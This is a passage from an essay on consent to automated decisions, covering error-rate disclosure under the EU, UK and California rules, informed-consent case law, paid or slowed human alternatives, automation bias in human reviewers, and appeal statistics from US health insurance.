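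A lawyer could argue that because a wrongful refusal is one of the likely consequences, the organisation should say how likely it is. The ruling doesn't settle that point. The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines come close to such a disclosure with an example of a lender that tells applicants it regularly tests its scoring methods, but the lender doesn't have to give the results.

The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about the possible risks before they explicitly consent to the transfer of their data to a country without adequate protection. Article 22 has no such rule for explicit consent to a machine decision. But that consent must still be informed, so a court could decide that a person who knew nothing about the risk of error hadn't validly agreed.

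The EU is phasing in its AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring programs, to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Lenders that use these programs will then have an accuracy figure, but the Act doesn't require them to pass it on to applicants.

### What the UK and California require

The ICO's draft guidance *What rights do people have?* (2026) says British organisations should tell people what data they use, why it is relevant, how they process it and what the effect is likely to be. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that after the decision they must also tell the person, without waiting to be asked, what influenced the result in their case, but neither page mentions an error rate.

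The ICO expects more in recruitment. Its *Transparency and safeguards*, part of a review of hiring tools, says employers should tell candidates how accurate the tool is, among other things. It found no employers doing so. This is only an expectation for now, but the draft guidance will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), so an accuracy requirement there would carry much more weight.

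The *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) from California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, would have required a business to tell consumers whether anyone had evaluated its program for validity, reliability and fairness, and what the evaluation found. The final rules don't include this requirement. Before using the program, a business must tell consumers the program's purpose, the kinds of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses that output and how it will decide the case of someone who opts out. Consumers therefore learn that a human process exists, but not whether it is more accurate than the program.

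A business may have no error rate to disclose. An earlier version of the hiring and pay exceptions required businesses to have evaluated the program. But the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the program now only has to work for the business's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate.

| Rules | Before the decision | After the decision | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
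| GDPR | The logic and likely consequences | An explanation of the result, on request | Not expressly required |
| UK GDPR | The logic and likely consequences | An explanation of the result, without a request | Not expressly required, but the regulator expects accuracy information in recruitment |
| California, from January 2027 | The purpose, how the program works and what happens after an opt-out | The logic and the result, on request | Not required |

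These laws require disclosure of a program's logic but not its error rate, which is odd because the logic is more sensitive. Competitors might copy it, and applicants might use it to manipulate their results. Neither group could gain much from knowing that a program wrongly refuses 6% of good applicants.

### Informed consent in medicine

Medicine has much more developed rules on what people must be told before they accept a risk. In 1959 a surgeon operated on the back of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old American, without telling him that the surgery carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and became partly paralysed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court ruled that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about the treatment, even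 if doctors don't customarily disclose it. The doctor must also describe the alternatives, including no treatment.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small and that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son has cerebral palsy as a result. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would care about it. It declined to set a percentage above which a risk counts, because the severity of the harm and the alternatives matter too.

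A provider might likewise fear that publishing the error rate will lead too many people to ask for a human. Under the material-risk test, this fear is a reason to publish the rate, since it means the figure would change people's choices.

The test fits the six facts well. It covers both the chance and the severity of a mistake, and treats the human track as an alternative the person should hear about. The British version also covers personal error rates, so a lender that knows its program does badly on short credit histories, and can see that an applicant has one, should tell the applicant.

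In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let the jury consider how a surgeon's risks compared with those of more experienced surgeons when deciding whether he had told his patient enough. He had told her that her brain operation carried a 2% risk of death or serious harm. Experts put the risk at about 15% for the best surgeons and 20–30% for someone with his limited experience. Courts in some other states have refused to allow such comparisons.

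### When nobody knows the error rate

The medical model works less well when nobody has measured the risk. Surgeons can usually quote complication rates from earlier patients, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals are hard to count. The lender could estimate how many there are by lending to a small random sample of the people it refused, or by asking experts to reassess their applications, but both cost money.

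A doctor doesn't have to disclose a risk that nobody could have known about. If the same rule applied to machine decisions, a provider could avoid disclosure by not testing its program. US federal rules for medical research are a better model. They require researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants that a treatment may carry unforeseeable risks. A provider could tell people that nobody has measured the program's error rate. Anyone who then chose the machine would be accepting an unknown risk. Some people will reasonably do that when the decision is about a $200 fine but not when it is about a heart drug.

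A short record without mistakes can also reassure people more than it should. The first phase of the Utah pilot had 250 patients. If a program makes no serious errors in that many cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (a common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of cases). A notice of "no serious errors so far" should therefore include the number of cases.

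### When an update changes the error rate

A surgeon's skill changes slowly, but a company can replace its model overnight with a better or worse one. For a single decision, the provider can test each version before use and state which version the error figures describe. Keeping people informed is harder when they agree once to a series of decisions, such as a prescription renewal every 90 days, because the model may change after they agree.

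The research rules also require researchers, where appropriate, to share new findings that might affect a participant's willingness to continue. A provider could do the same whenever an update might change someone's choice of track. In the worked example, an applicant who would lose $3,000 from a wrongful refusal should prefer the machine until its error rate passes about 9.3%, so a rise from 6% to 7% doesn't change their choice. But for an applicant who would lose $7,000, the same rise makes the human the better choice. A provider that doesn't know what its customers stand to lose should therefore report even fairly small changes in the error rate.

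### Other limits of the medical analogy

Patients who consent to surgery accept the risks that remain when the surgeon takes proper care, but not the risk of carelessness. An error rate includes both unavoidable mistakes and ones that better data or testing would have prevented, so someone who accepts a 6% risk of error hasn't necessarily accepted the preventable mistakes.

Doctors must also talk to their patients. The court in *Montgomery* said that neither large amounts of technical information nor a signature on a form is enough. The machine track is cheap largely because it avoids this kind of conversation, and a lender doesn't owe applicants the same care that a doctor owes patients. A written notice therefore has to convey more of what people need to know than a medical consent form does.

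### How well people understand error rates

People badly misjudge risks that are described without numbers. *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients About the Side Effects of Medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) reports a study of 120 patients on cholesterol drugs, who read about a side effect in either words or numbers. Patients who read that constipation was "common", which officially means that 1–10% of people get it, put the risk at 34% on average. Those who saw a number put it at 8%. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18% and 2%. A warning that decisions "may contain errors" is vaguer still, so it could easily scare people away from an accurate program or reassure them about a poor one.

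Whether to use percentages or frequencies, such as "6 in 100", depends on what the reader has to do with the numbers. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. The doctors got 10% of the answers right when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of people. An applicant faces a similar problem if a notice gives the overall error rate and they have to work out the risk for someone with a good case.

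Percentages may be better for simply comparing risks. Woloshin and Schwartz (2011), in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, showed 2,944 American adults tables about drugs in one of five formats. Of those shown percentages, 73% passed a comprehension test, compared with 68% of those shown numbers out of 1,000. On one question about the difference between two risks, 72% and 43% answered correctly, respectively.

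The two results are compatible. Counts help people combine several numbers, but a provider can do that calculation for them and state the chance of a wrongful refusal directly. "6 in 100" is then almost the same as a percentage. Both tracks should use the same denominator, because "1 in 17" and "1 in 25" are much harder to compare than 6 in 100 and 4 in 100.

These studies are about medicine, and there is less evidence on AI. The closest recent test is the 2026 hiring experiment described earlier, but we can't tell from it whether job seekers understood the error rates they saw. In research for the ICO, job seekers asked to be told when and how employers use automation, what data it processes and how it reaches decisions. Accuracy isn't on that list, so some people may ignore an error rate even if a notice states it clearly.

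### A notice people could use

A lender might currently write: "We use automated systems to assess applications. Decisions may contain errors." The version below covers all six facts except the overall error rate, which the applicant doesn't need. Its figures are invented.

> A program will decide your application within a day, for $20. If you prefer, a loan officer will decide it instead, which takes about 30 days and costs $120. Out of every 100 people who should get a loan, the program wrongly refuses 6 and our loan officers wrongly refuse 4. For people with a credit history shorter than two years, those numbers rise to about 12 and 10, but these figures are rough because we tested only 200 people in this group. If we refuse you, you can't apply to us again for three months, but the refusal won't appear on your credit file. A loan officer will review any refusal free of charge, usually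 within 10 days. Out of every 100 people who were wrongly refused and asked for a review, about 50 then got the loan. To measure the error rates, we tested the current version of the program and our loan officers on the applications of 2,000 past applicants. Independent experts picked out these applicants in September 2026 as people who should have got a loan. If we change the program and it makes more mistakes, we will update this notice.

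The notice gives the rate of wrongful refusals but not the rate of wrongful approvals. A careful lender would add the second rate, because a loan that someone can't afford to repay also harms the borrower. A prescription service would need to put wrongful approvals first and say what harm they could do.

The figures for people with short credit histories are uncertain because the test included only 200 of them. A measured rate of 12% is consistent with a true rate from about 8% to 17%, so the lender can't tell whether the program or its loan officers do better for this group. Leaving the group out for that reason would mislead its members, who would assume that the 6% applied to them.

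A lender that hasn't tested its program can't write most of this notice, but it can still honestly say: "Nobody has measured how often this program wrongly refuses people. We don't know whether it makes more mistakes than our loan officers." Few companies would want to publish that, so a rule requiring it might persuade them to test their programs.

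## Whether a lower price or shorter wait leaves consent free

An applicant who reads a notice like that lender's knows the risk but may not be accepting it freely. A loan officer's decision costs $100 more than the program's $20 and takes about a month.

Under European data protection law, whether consent is free matters only if the organisation relies on consent, and a lender with another legal ground doesn't have to.

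### When consent counts as freely given

*Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay*, from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, lists four tests for whether consent is free. People must be able to refuse without suffering harm or damage. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, making a service conditional on data use that the service doesn't need counts heavily against an organisation. There must be no clear imbalance of power that makes people feel compelled to agree. People must be able to accept one use of their data without accepting others. The organisation has to pass all four tests and be able to prove it.

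A lender that really needs a machine to decide can use the contract exception and doesn't have to ask for consent. Otherwise, the rule on bundling stops it from making the loan conditional on accepting a machine decision, so a lender that relies on consent must offer another way to get the loan. The EDPB doesn't let organisations point to a competitor instead.

Most public bodies and employers can't rely on consent because they have more power than the people they ask for it. The traffic court could hardly do so, since drivers can't take their tickets to another court. Private firms can't always rely on consent either, because people may feel they have no realistic alternative. A borrower whom three banks have already refused may feel this way about the fourth.

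### Whether a fee or a queue is a detriment

A $100 fee for refusing the machine looks like a detriment. But if a loan officer spends two hours on the application at $50 an hour, the fee only covers the work the applicant asked for. The EU regulators' general 2020 guidelines on consent give some support to both views. They don't rule out every incentive, provided the organisation can show that consent was still free, but they also say that withdrawing consent shouldn't cost people anything.

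Even a fee that reflects the lender's costs can make consent unfree, because the legal test is the effect on the person. An applicant with $60 in the bank can't pay $120, whether or not the lender makes a profit. The EDPB therefore wants organisations to ask first whether any fee is appropriate, and only then how much it should be. Similarly, even if a month's wait reflects a real shortage of loan officers, an applicant who needs a car to start a job on Monday may have to accept the machine decision.

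Charging extra for a human decision is harder to defend under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, which requires organisations to act free of charge when people use their rights under Articles 15 to 22. Those rights include human review after a machine decision. A lawyer could argue that refusing a machine decision beforehand should also be free, though that is a less natural reading. Even if the argument fails, the fee is less of a burden because an applicant who can't afford $120 can take the $20 machine decision and have a person review any refusal for free.

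### The UK regulator's view

The ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), another part of its draft guidance, says organisations in a position of power should avoid relying on consent to automated decisions. Consent is also invalid if an organisation makes it a condition of a service that doesn't need that use of the data. Asking for consent is misleading if the organisation would go ahead on another legal ground after a refusal. The draft doesn't discuss fees or queues.

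Most of the employers in the ICO's review of hiring tools relied on either contract or consent as their legal basis. The ICO's *Lawful basis* says that consent is unlikely to be valid at most stages of recruitment, because candidates may think that refusing will end their application. One employer let candidates refuse a behavioural assessment, but they had to email a reason, which the law doesn't require, and the recruitment team then phoned to ask about it.

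To make consent more credible, the ICO suggests offering a clear alternative without automated decisions and making sure that choosing it doesn't disadvantage the candidate. Whether a delay is a disadvantage depends on how the employer hires. A slower human review does no harm if the employer chooses whom to interview only after staff have read every application. But if the employer fills places as good candidates appear, the job may be taken while someone waits three weeks for a human decision.

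However, the ICO would mostly prefer employers to stop asking for consent and rely on their legitimate interests instead. That avoids sham choices, but it could leave candidates with less say before a decision is made. They would have only the general right to object, which an employer can override, and a human review afterwards.

### The dispute over "consent or pay"

European regulators and courts have debated paid alternatives mainly in connection with advertising. Under a *consent or pay* model, users of a website either agree to tracking for targeted advertising or pay for a version without it. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that users must be free to refuse unnecessary data processing without giving up the service. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".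 The Court also said a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether the consent was free.

Four months later Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a choice between full tracking and a monthly subscription, as the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) describes. The EDPB concluded in 2024 that large platforms can't obtain valid consent this way in most cases. Users who neither agree nor pay lose access to a service they may rely on, and they can't take their contacts with them. The EDPB warned against turning data protection into "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy" and recommended a free third option with advertising that uses little or no personal data.

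Barczentewicz, in *A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta*, objects that the EDPB arguably stretches "freely given" beyond what the Court said, since the Court mentioned a fee. The European Publishers Council's *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) argues that journalism costs the same to produce however it is funded, so tighter rules on advertising will lead to more paywalls.

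In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the largest platforms, for not offering an equivalent version that used less data. Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026) reports that Meta added a free version with less personalised advertising in January 2026, and that its appeal was still open in July. In the third quarter, Meta's advertising revenue grew 18% in Europe and 33% in the United States and Canada. An analyst blamed the new version for part of Europe's slowdown. If that is right, offering a free alternative can cost a company a lot, though Meta is still growing fast while offering one. Dinheiro Vivo's *Organização dos Consumidores da UE alerta que modelo da Meta viola normas* reports that BEUC still considers the consent invalid, partly because the wording steers users towards full tracking.

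An Austrian court gave a narrower ruling in August 2025 on the newspaper Der Standard, whose readers accept tracking or pay €9.90 a month. It held the consent invalid because readers had to accept every purpose or none. MLex's *‘Pay or OK’ model of Der Standard partially violates EU’s GDPR* (2025) notes that the court didn't declare the model itself illegal. The court also allowed an appeal.

noyb, which campaigns against these models and is involved in the case, says that 99.9% of users accept tracking under them, while only 1–7% want it when asked openly. That gap doesn't prove compulsion. Many readers may mildly dislike tracking and prefer to keep their €9.90, just as many people in Bambauer and Risch's survey gave up a human decision for a better price. But if the 99.9% is right, the paid option protects hardly anyone.

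The latest development is a non-binding opinion of 19 November by Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarised in the Court's *Advocate General Medina* (2026). Medina argues that people who hand over data for commercial use are paying for the service, so a company can't call it free, though it could still trade the service for data. If the Court agrees, a lender that used applicants' data to sell advertising couldn't advertise its machine decisions as "free", but one that used the data only to decide the loan could.

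### What carries over to paying for a human decision

The cost argument is stronger for a human decision than for a website without tracking. A platform that stops tracking someone loses revenue but has little extra work to do, whereas a lender must pay a loan officer to review each additional application. But losing access to a job or a medicine does more harm than losing access to Instagram.

Under the EDPB's account of an "equivalent alternative", the alternative may be worse only where that follows directly from leaving out the data processing the person refused. Applied to waiting times for a loan, this would allow for the time an officer needs to read the file but not for any delay the lender had added.

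The lender could offer a free third option here too. It could provide a human decision at three speeds and prices, or waive the fee for people on low incomes. The Austrian ruling suggests that the lender should also ask for consent to the machine decision separately from consent to any other use of the data, such as training the program. These points are drawn by analogy, since the EDPB's opinion covers only advertising on large platforms, and a court might well be more lenient with a small lender.

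### California's ban on penalties

Section 1798.125 of the California Civil Code, *Consumers' Right of No Retaliation* (2023), forbids a business to charge someone a different price, or give them worse service, because they used a privacy right. The ban expressly includes discounts. According to Prighter's *Discriminatory Practices*, which reproduces the state's regulations, the ban also protects rights that the regulations create. These will soon include the right to opt out of some machine decisions.

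The main exception allows a price difference that is reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data to the business. This could justify charging more to someone who stops a shop from selling their data. It doesn't justify a surcharge for human review, because someone who opts out of a lender's automated decision still gives the loan officer the same bank statements. The data are worth about as much either way, and the extra cost is the officer's time. Prighter's *Calculating the Value of Consumer Data* lets a business consider some expenses, including the cost of selling data, but a loan officer's wages are mostly the cost of making a decision.

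A $100 surcharge for opting out would therefore probably be illegal even if it only covered the lender's costs, and so would a $100 discount for accepting a machine decision. It is less clear whether a longer wait would be illegal. The lender could argue that the applicant waits because people take longer to decide, not because the applicant opted out.

If the lender can't charge for opting out, it has to spread the cost across all applicants. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 applicants opt out and each opt-out costs $100 more to process, so everyone pays an extra $10. If 500 opt out, everyone pays an extra $50, and much of the saving from automation is gone. The lender can usually avoid this by offering a human appeal instead of an opt-out. The ban on charging also doesn't help most people who borrow for personal use, since the privacy act's exemption for lenders applies here too.

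### Inducement, exploitation and lack of alternatives

A discount might tempt people to ignore the risk, a problem research ethicists call *undue inducement*. In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021), Halpern and colleagues tested for this by offering real payments for joining medical trials. In a trial on giving up smoking, 22% of people enrolled when offered nothing and 47% when offered $500, but the researchers found no evidence that the money made people overlook the risks. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Undue Inducement* (2005) that payment is a problem only when it draws people into risks no sensible person would take, and that the remedy is to rule out such risks.

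The loan example supports Emanuel up to a point. The discount leads an applicant to the better choice if a wrongful refusal would cost them $3,000, but it could tempt an applicant into the worse one if the refusal would cost them $10,000. A smaller discount would help the second applicant but hurt the first, while clearly stated error rates would help both.

Exploitation is a separate complaint, because it can apply to a deal that benefits both sides. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer describes it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and suggests comparing the price with the price in a competitive market. If the only lender in town charges $400 for a human decision that costs it $100, some applicants will gladly pay but still have reason to feel cheated.

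The lender could reply that nobody is worse off than if it offered no human decisions. That reply is reasonable if the lender had no duty to offer them. It fails where the law requires the lender to offer them, because applicants are then paying extra for something the lender owed them.

It is harder to judge whether the discount exploits people when they are poor. If people short of money mostly choose the machine decision, they bear most of its extra errors, but banning the discount would cost each of them $100. Correcting mistakes for free would reduce their risk without raising the price.

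Some philosophers say that a choice isn't free without an acceptable alternative. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options. A patient in Utah who is about to run out of tablets and can't see a doctor for two months hardly has that, but taking away the AI renewal would leave the patient with even fewer options. It matters who caused the shortage. Doctronic didn't create Utah's lack of doctors, whereas a bank that closes its loan desk has itself removed the alternative. The patient's consent may be good enough for Doctronic to act on, while the state still has reason to provide more doctors.

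### Testing three offers

Three versions of the lender's offer show how much depends on what happened to the human track:

- **A discount for the machine.** Everyone used to pay $120 for a loan officer's decision. The lender adds the program at $20 and leaves the human track as it was.
- **A surcharge for the human.** Everyone used to pay $20 for a loan officer's decision. The program now costs $20, and a loan officer costs $120.
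- **A slow queue.** Both tracks cost $20. Loan officers could decide within five days, but the lender makes applicants wait 30 so that more of them choose the program.

The first two offers end with the same prices, and a new customer couldn't tell them apart. In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off than they would be in the normal course of events. The discount is an offer, since applicants can still have what they had before. The surcharge is closer to a threat, because they must pay $100 more to keep it.

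The old price isn't always the right comparison. If the lender charged $20 for a human decision and lost $100 on each one, it may be entitled to raise the price. A better test is what a human decision would cost, and how long it would take, if the program didn't exist. The discount passes this test, and so does the surcharge if the lender would have had to raise the price anyway. The surcharge fails if it is meant to push people towards the program.

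Even an honest lender may find this test hard to meet. Suppose its loan desk costs $60,000 a year plus $60 per application. With 1,000 applications, each costs $120. If 800 applicants move to the program, each of the remaining 200 costs $360. A $360 fee would reflect the lender's costs, but many applicants could not afford the human track because other people had left it. If the lender kept the price at $120, it would have to recover $48,000 elsewhere, which is $60 for each person who uses the program.

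The slow queue fails on any comparison. Its 25 unnecessary days cost the applicant $50 at $2 a day, or $250 at $10 a day, and unlike a surcharge, the delay doesn't pay for anyone's work.

| Offer | Free consent under the GDPR | California, where the opt-out applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount for the machine | Probably, if applicants can realistically afford the human track | Probably illegal |
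| Surcharge for the human | Doubtful; more likely if the fee only covers cost and people who can't pay have another option | Probably illegal |
| Human queue slowed on purpose | No | Probably illegal, if someone can prove the purpose |

Proving the purpose would be hard because a lender can slow the queue just by not replacing loan officers who leave. A regulator could compare waiting times and staffing before and after the program's launch and check how long files sit untouched. If officers spend two hours on a file that takes 30 days, and have time to spare, the lender needs a good explanation for the rest of the wait.

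## Whether the human option is real and errors get corrected

An applicant who pays $120 and waits 30 days for a loan officer expects the officer to judge the application, but the officer may open the file, see a program's score and follow it. The applicant then faces something close to the program's 6% chance of a wrongful refusal, despite having paid extra for the officer's 4%. On the machine track, an applicant who appeals may get a reviewer who approves whatever the program decided, so in both cases a person signs a decision that the program has in effect made.

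### What counts as a human decision

The ICO's test is whether a trained person with the authority to change the outcome considers the relevant facts of every case while change is still possible. The draft guidance adds that this person should understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and that the organisation should record how they took part. The ICO also warns that reviewers find profiling hard to explain or challenge. For example, a loan officer with the authority to overrule a low score may not know why it is low, and so may have no reason to overrule it.

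An outsider can hardly check how far a person is involved in a decision, and organisations have a motive to overstate it, because the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and treats this as a sign that people remain involved in many of them. It also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% said they check them significantly. But both the labels and the survey answers come from the organisations themselves, and the survey doesn't show how often a check changes a decision.

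*The right to human decision* predicts that hybrid decision-makers will blur the line between human and AI decisions, and argues that governments need to deal with this problem before they put a right to a human decision into practice. The line is already blurred in hiring, where some employers let a program screen applicants and have a manager choose among those who pass. A human decides whom to hire, but the decision is solely automated for the applicants the program rejects, because no human ever sees them.

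Job seekers don't seem to mind much if an AI rejects applicants before a human sees them. The 1,919 respondents in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* were only 3 percentage points more likely to pick a system where the AI makes suggestions and a human decides than one where the AI screens first. This margin hardly changed when the AI wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants instead of 10%, even though a human can't correct those rejections when the AI screens first. Perhaps many respondents didn't notice this difference between the systems.

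### What happens when people can adjust a program's answer

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether letting people correct a program improves its results. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentile points. A randomly chosen 108 participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

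Participants who couldn't adjust the model's estimate chose the model 66% of the time. Being able to adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points. But the adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

These participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but they didn't know which ones to change. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller adjustments to the ones with large errors. They also made smaller changes to the model's estimates than to the other person's.

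The loss of accuracy was small, and participants may have failed to catch large errors because they saw the same nine facts as the model. When the model was badly wrong, the student had probably done much better or worse than similar students, and nobody could tell that from the profile. A loan officer who can phone the applicant has a better chance of spotting such a case.

The participants were also making predictions about strangers, so the study doesn't show how people choose when the decision is about themselves. Still, it suggests that a provider can make a machine more attractive by adding a human check that doesn't make it more accurate.

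### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in hiring. In each of 1,526 trials, completed by 528 people in total, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and indicated their race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

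The candidates were about equally good, so people gave up little by following the AI. The experiment doesn't show that they would pass over a much stronger candidate to follow it. But close cases are common in hiring, and candidates in those cases have the most to gain from a person who thinks independently.

Professionals did no better at resisting a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The staff followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated, so a provider can't show that its staff catch errors just by reporting that they often disagree with its program. In its summary of the study, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

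Some of the largest effects come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had first built trust with ten correct suggestions in a row, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, far more than a good product should get wrong.

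In a newer trial, doctors in Pakistan who had trained in using AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. According to Patel, a doctor who writes a newsletter on healthcare AI, those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The trial was small, with 44 participants according to its entry on Veeva, a clinical trials site. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

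Other research is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found a much weaker effect or none. In the courts, *Man and machine* reports that the first field trial of a decision aid, with 1,891 cases, found no measurable effect, and argues that this should calm fears of automation bias among judges. A language model's fluent written advice might persuade people more than older tools do, but the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* haven't tested that directly.

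A loan officer who knows the work and has time for it may well give an applicant an independent judgement, but a rushed one may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A lender could create this problem by letting officers accept the program's result with one click but making them write a justification for every exception.

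It also matters when people see the AI's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that the human and the AI assess each case separately, with a second person deciding if they disagree. It finds that this nearly always works better for trained professionals than giving them the AI's advice. But separate assessment takes more human time, which the machine track is meant to save.

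A provider could test its reviewers by slipping some decisions it knows are wrong into their normal work and counting how many they correct. It should also include some decisions it knows are correct, because reviewers can wrongly reject those too. *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, from the French data protection regulator CNIL, notes that some people reject a system's suggestions on principle.

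Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to strengthen people's agency by other means. The experiments support part of this criticism, since having a person in the process does not guarantee accuracy. But in most of them the reviewer had only the file and the machine's answer, whereas in an appeal the affected person can add evidence that the machine never had.

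### Following an appeal from start to finish

Before the earlier loan applicant, whose credit file wrongly shows a missed payment, can challenge the program's refusal, they have to know that there has been a decision and that they can challenge it. Borrowers usually hear about a refusal, but a job applicant who gets no reply may not know that a program rejected them. Many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey cited in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, only 40% of insured adults believed they could take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and another 51% weren't sure.

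The applicant then needs grounds for an appeal. They can disprove "missed payment in March" with a bank statement, but they can do little with "score too low". Vague reasons are common in insurers' reports to the US government on plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. "Other" made up 36% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing claims from doctors and hospitals in the plan's network, though they may give patients a better explanation.

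Most people never file an appeal. Insurers on HealthCare.gov refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or 3 in every 1,000.

When a patient appeals a refusal, the insurer first reviews its own decision. In 2024 it upheld 66% of the refusals that patients appealed. Patients can take some of these cases to an independent reviewer, but did so for only about 4% of them. Someone the insurer has turned down twice may well assume that trying again is pointless, even though this would be the first review outside the insurer.

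If the appeal succeeds, someone still has to correct the mistake fully. The reviewer may approve only part of what the person asked for. A lender may grant the loan without getting the credit file corrected, and the next lender's program could then refuse the same applicant for the same reason.

The last step is to repair the harm the error caused before it was corrected. Approving the loan later doesn't refund a month of taxi fares, and a treatment approved late may work less well. Compensation usually requires a separate claim, which the person may have agreed not to make.

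### How often people appeal and win

The table adds two groups from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, mainly covers people over 65. The government runs traditional Medicare, while private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans. Both require advance approval for some kinds of care.

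| | HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the person was refused | Payment after treatment | Approval before treatment | Approval before treatment |
| Refusals, including partial ones for Medicare Advantage | 85 million | 4.1 million | 72,000 |
| Share appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 34% | 81%, at least in part | 29% |
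| Successful appeals as a share of all refusals | 0.1% | 9.3% | 1.8% |

The HealthCare.gov figure exaggerates how passive people are. Many of those refusals are for administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim, and insurers may have paid some of the others after the patient or doctor filed a new claim. The Medicare figures are a better guide because those refusals come while the person is still waiting for care, and even there about nine in ten go unchallenged.

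None of these figures separates machine decisions from human ones. They indicate what people do after a refusal, but not how often programs are wrong.

### Why the success rate doesn't reveal the error rate

The Medicare Advantage figures don't show what share of insurers' refusals were wrong. About 81% of appealed refusals were overturned, but only 11.5% of refusals were appealed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. That share could be anywhere from about 9%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to about 98%, if every one of them was wrong.

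Even 9% isn't a firm minimum. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the first request, in which case the first decision may have been right on the evidence available. Reviewers can also approve requests they should refuse.

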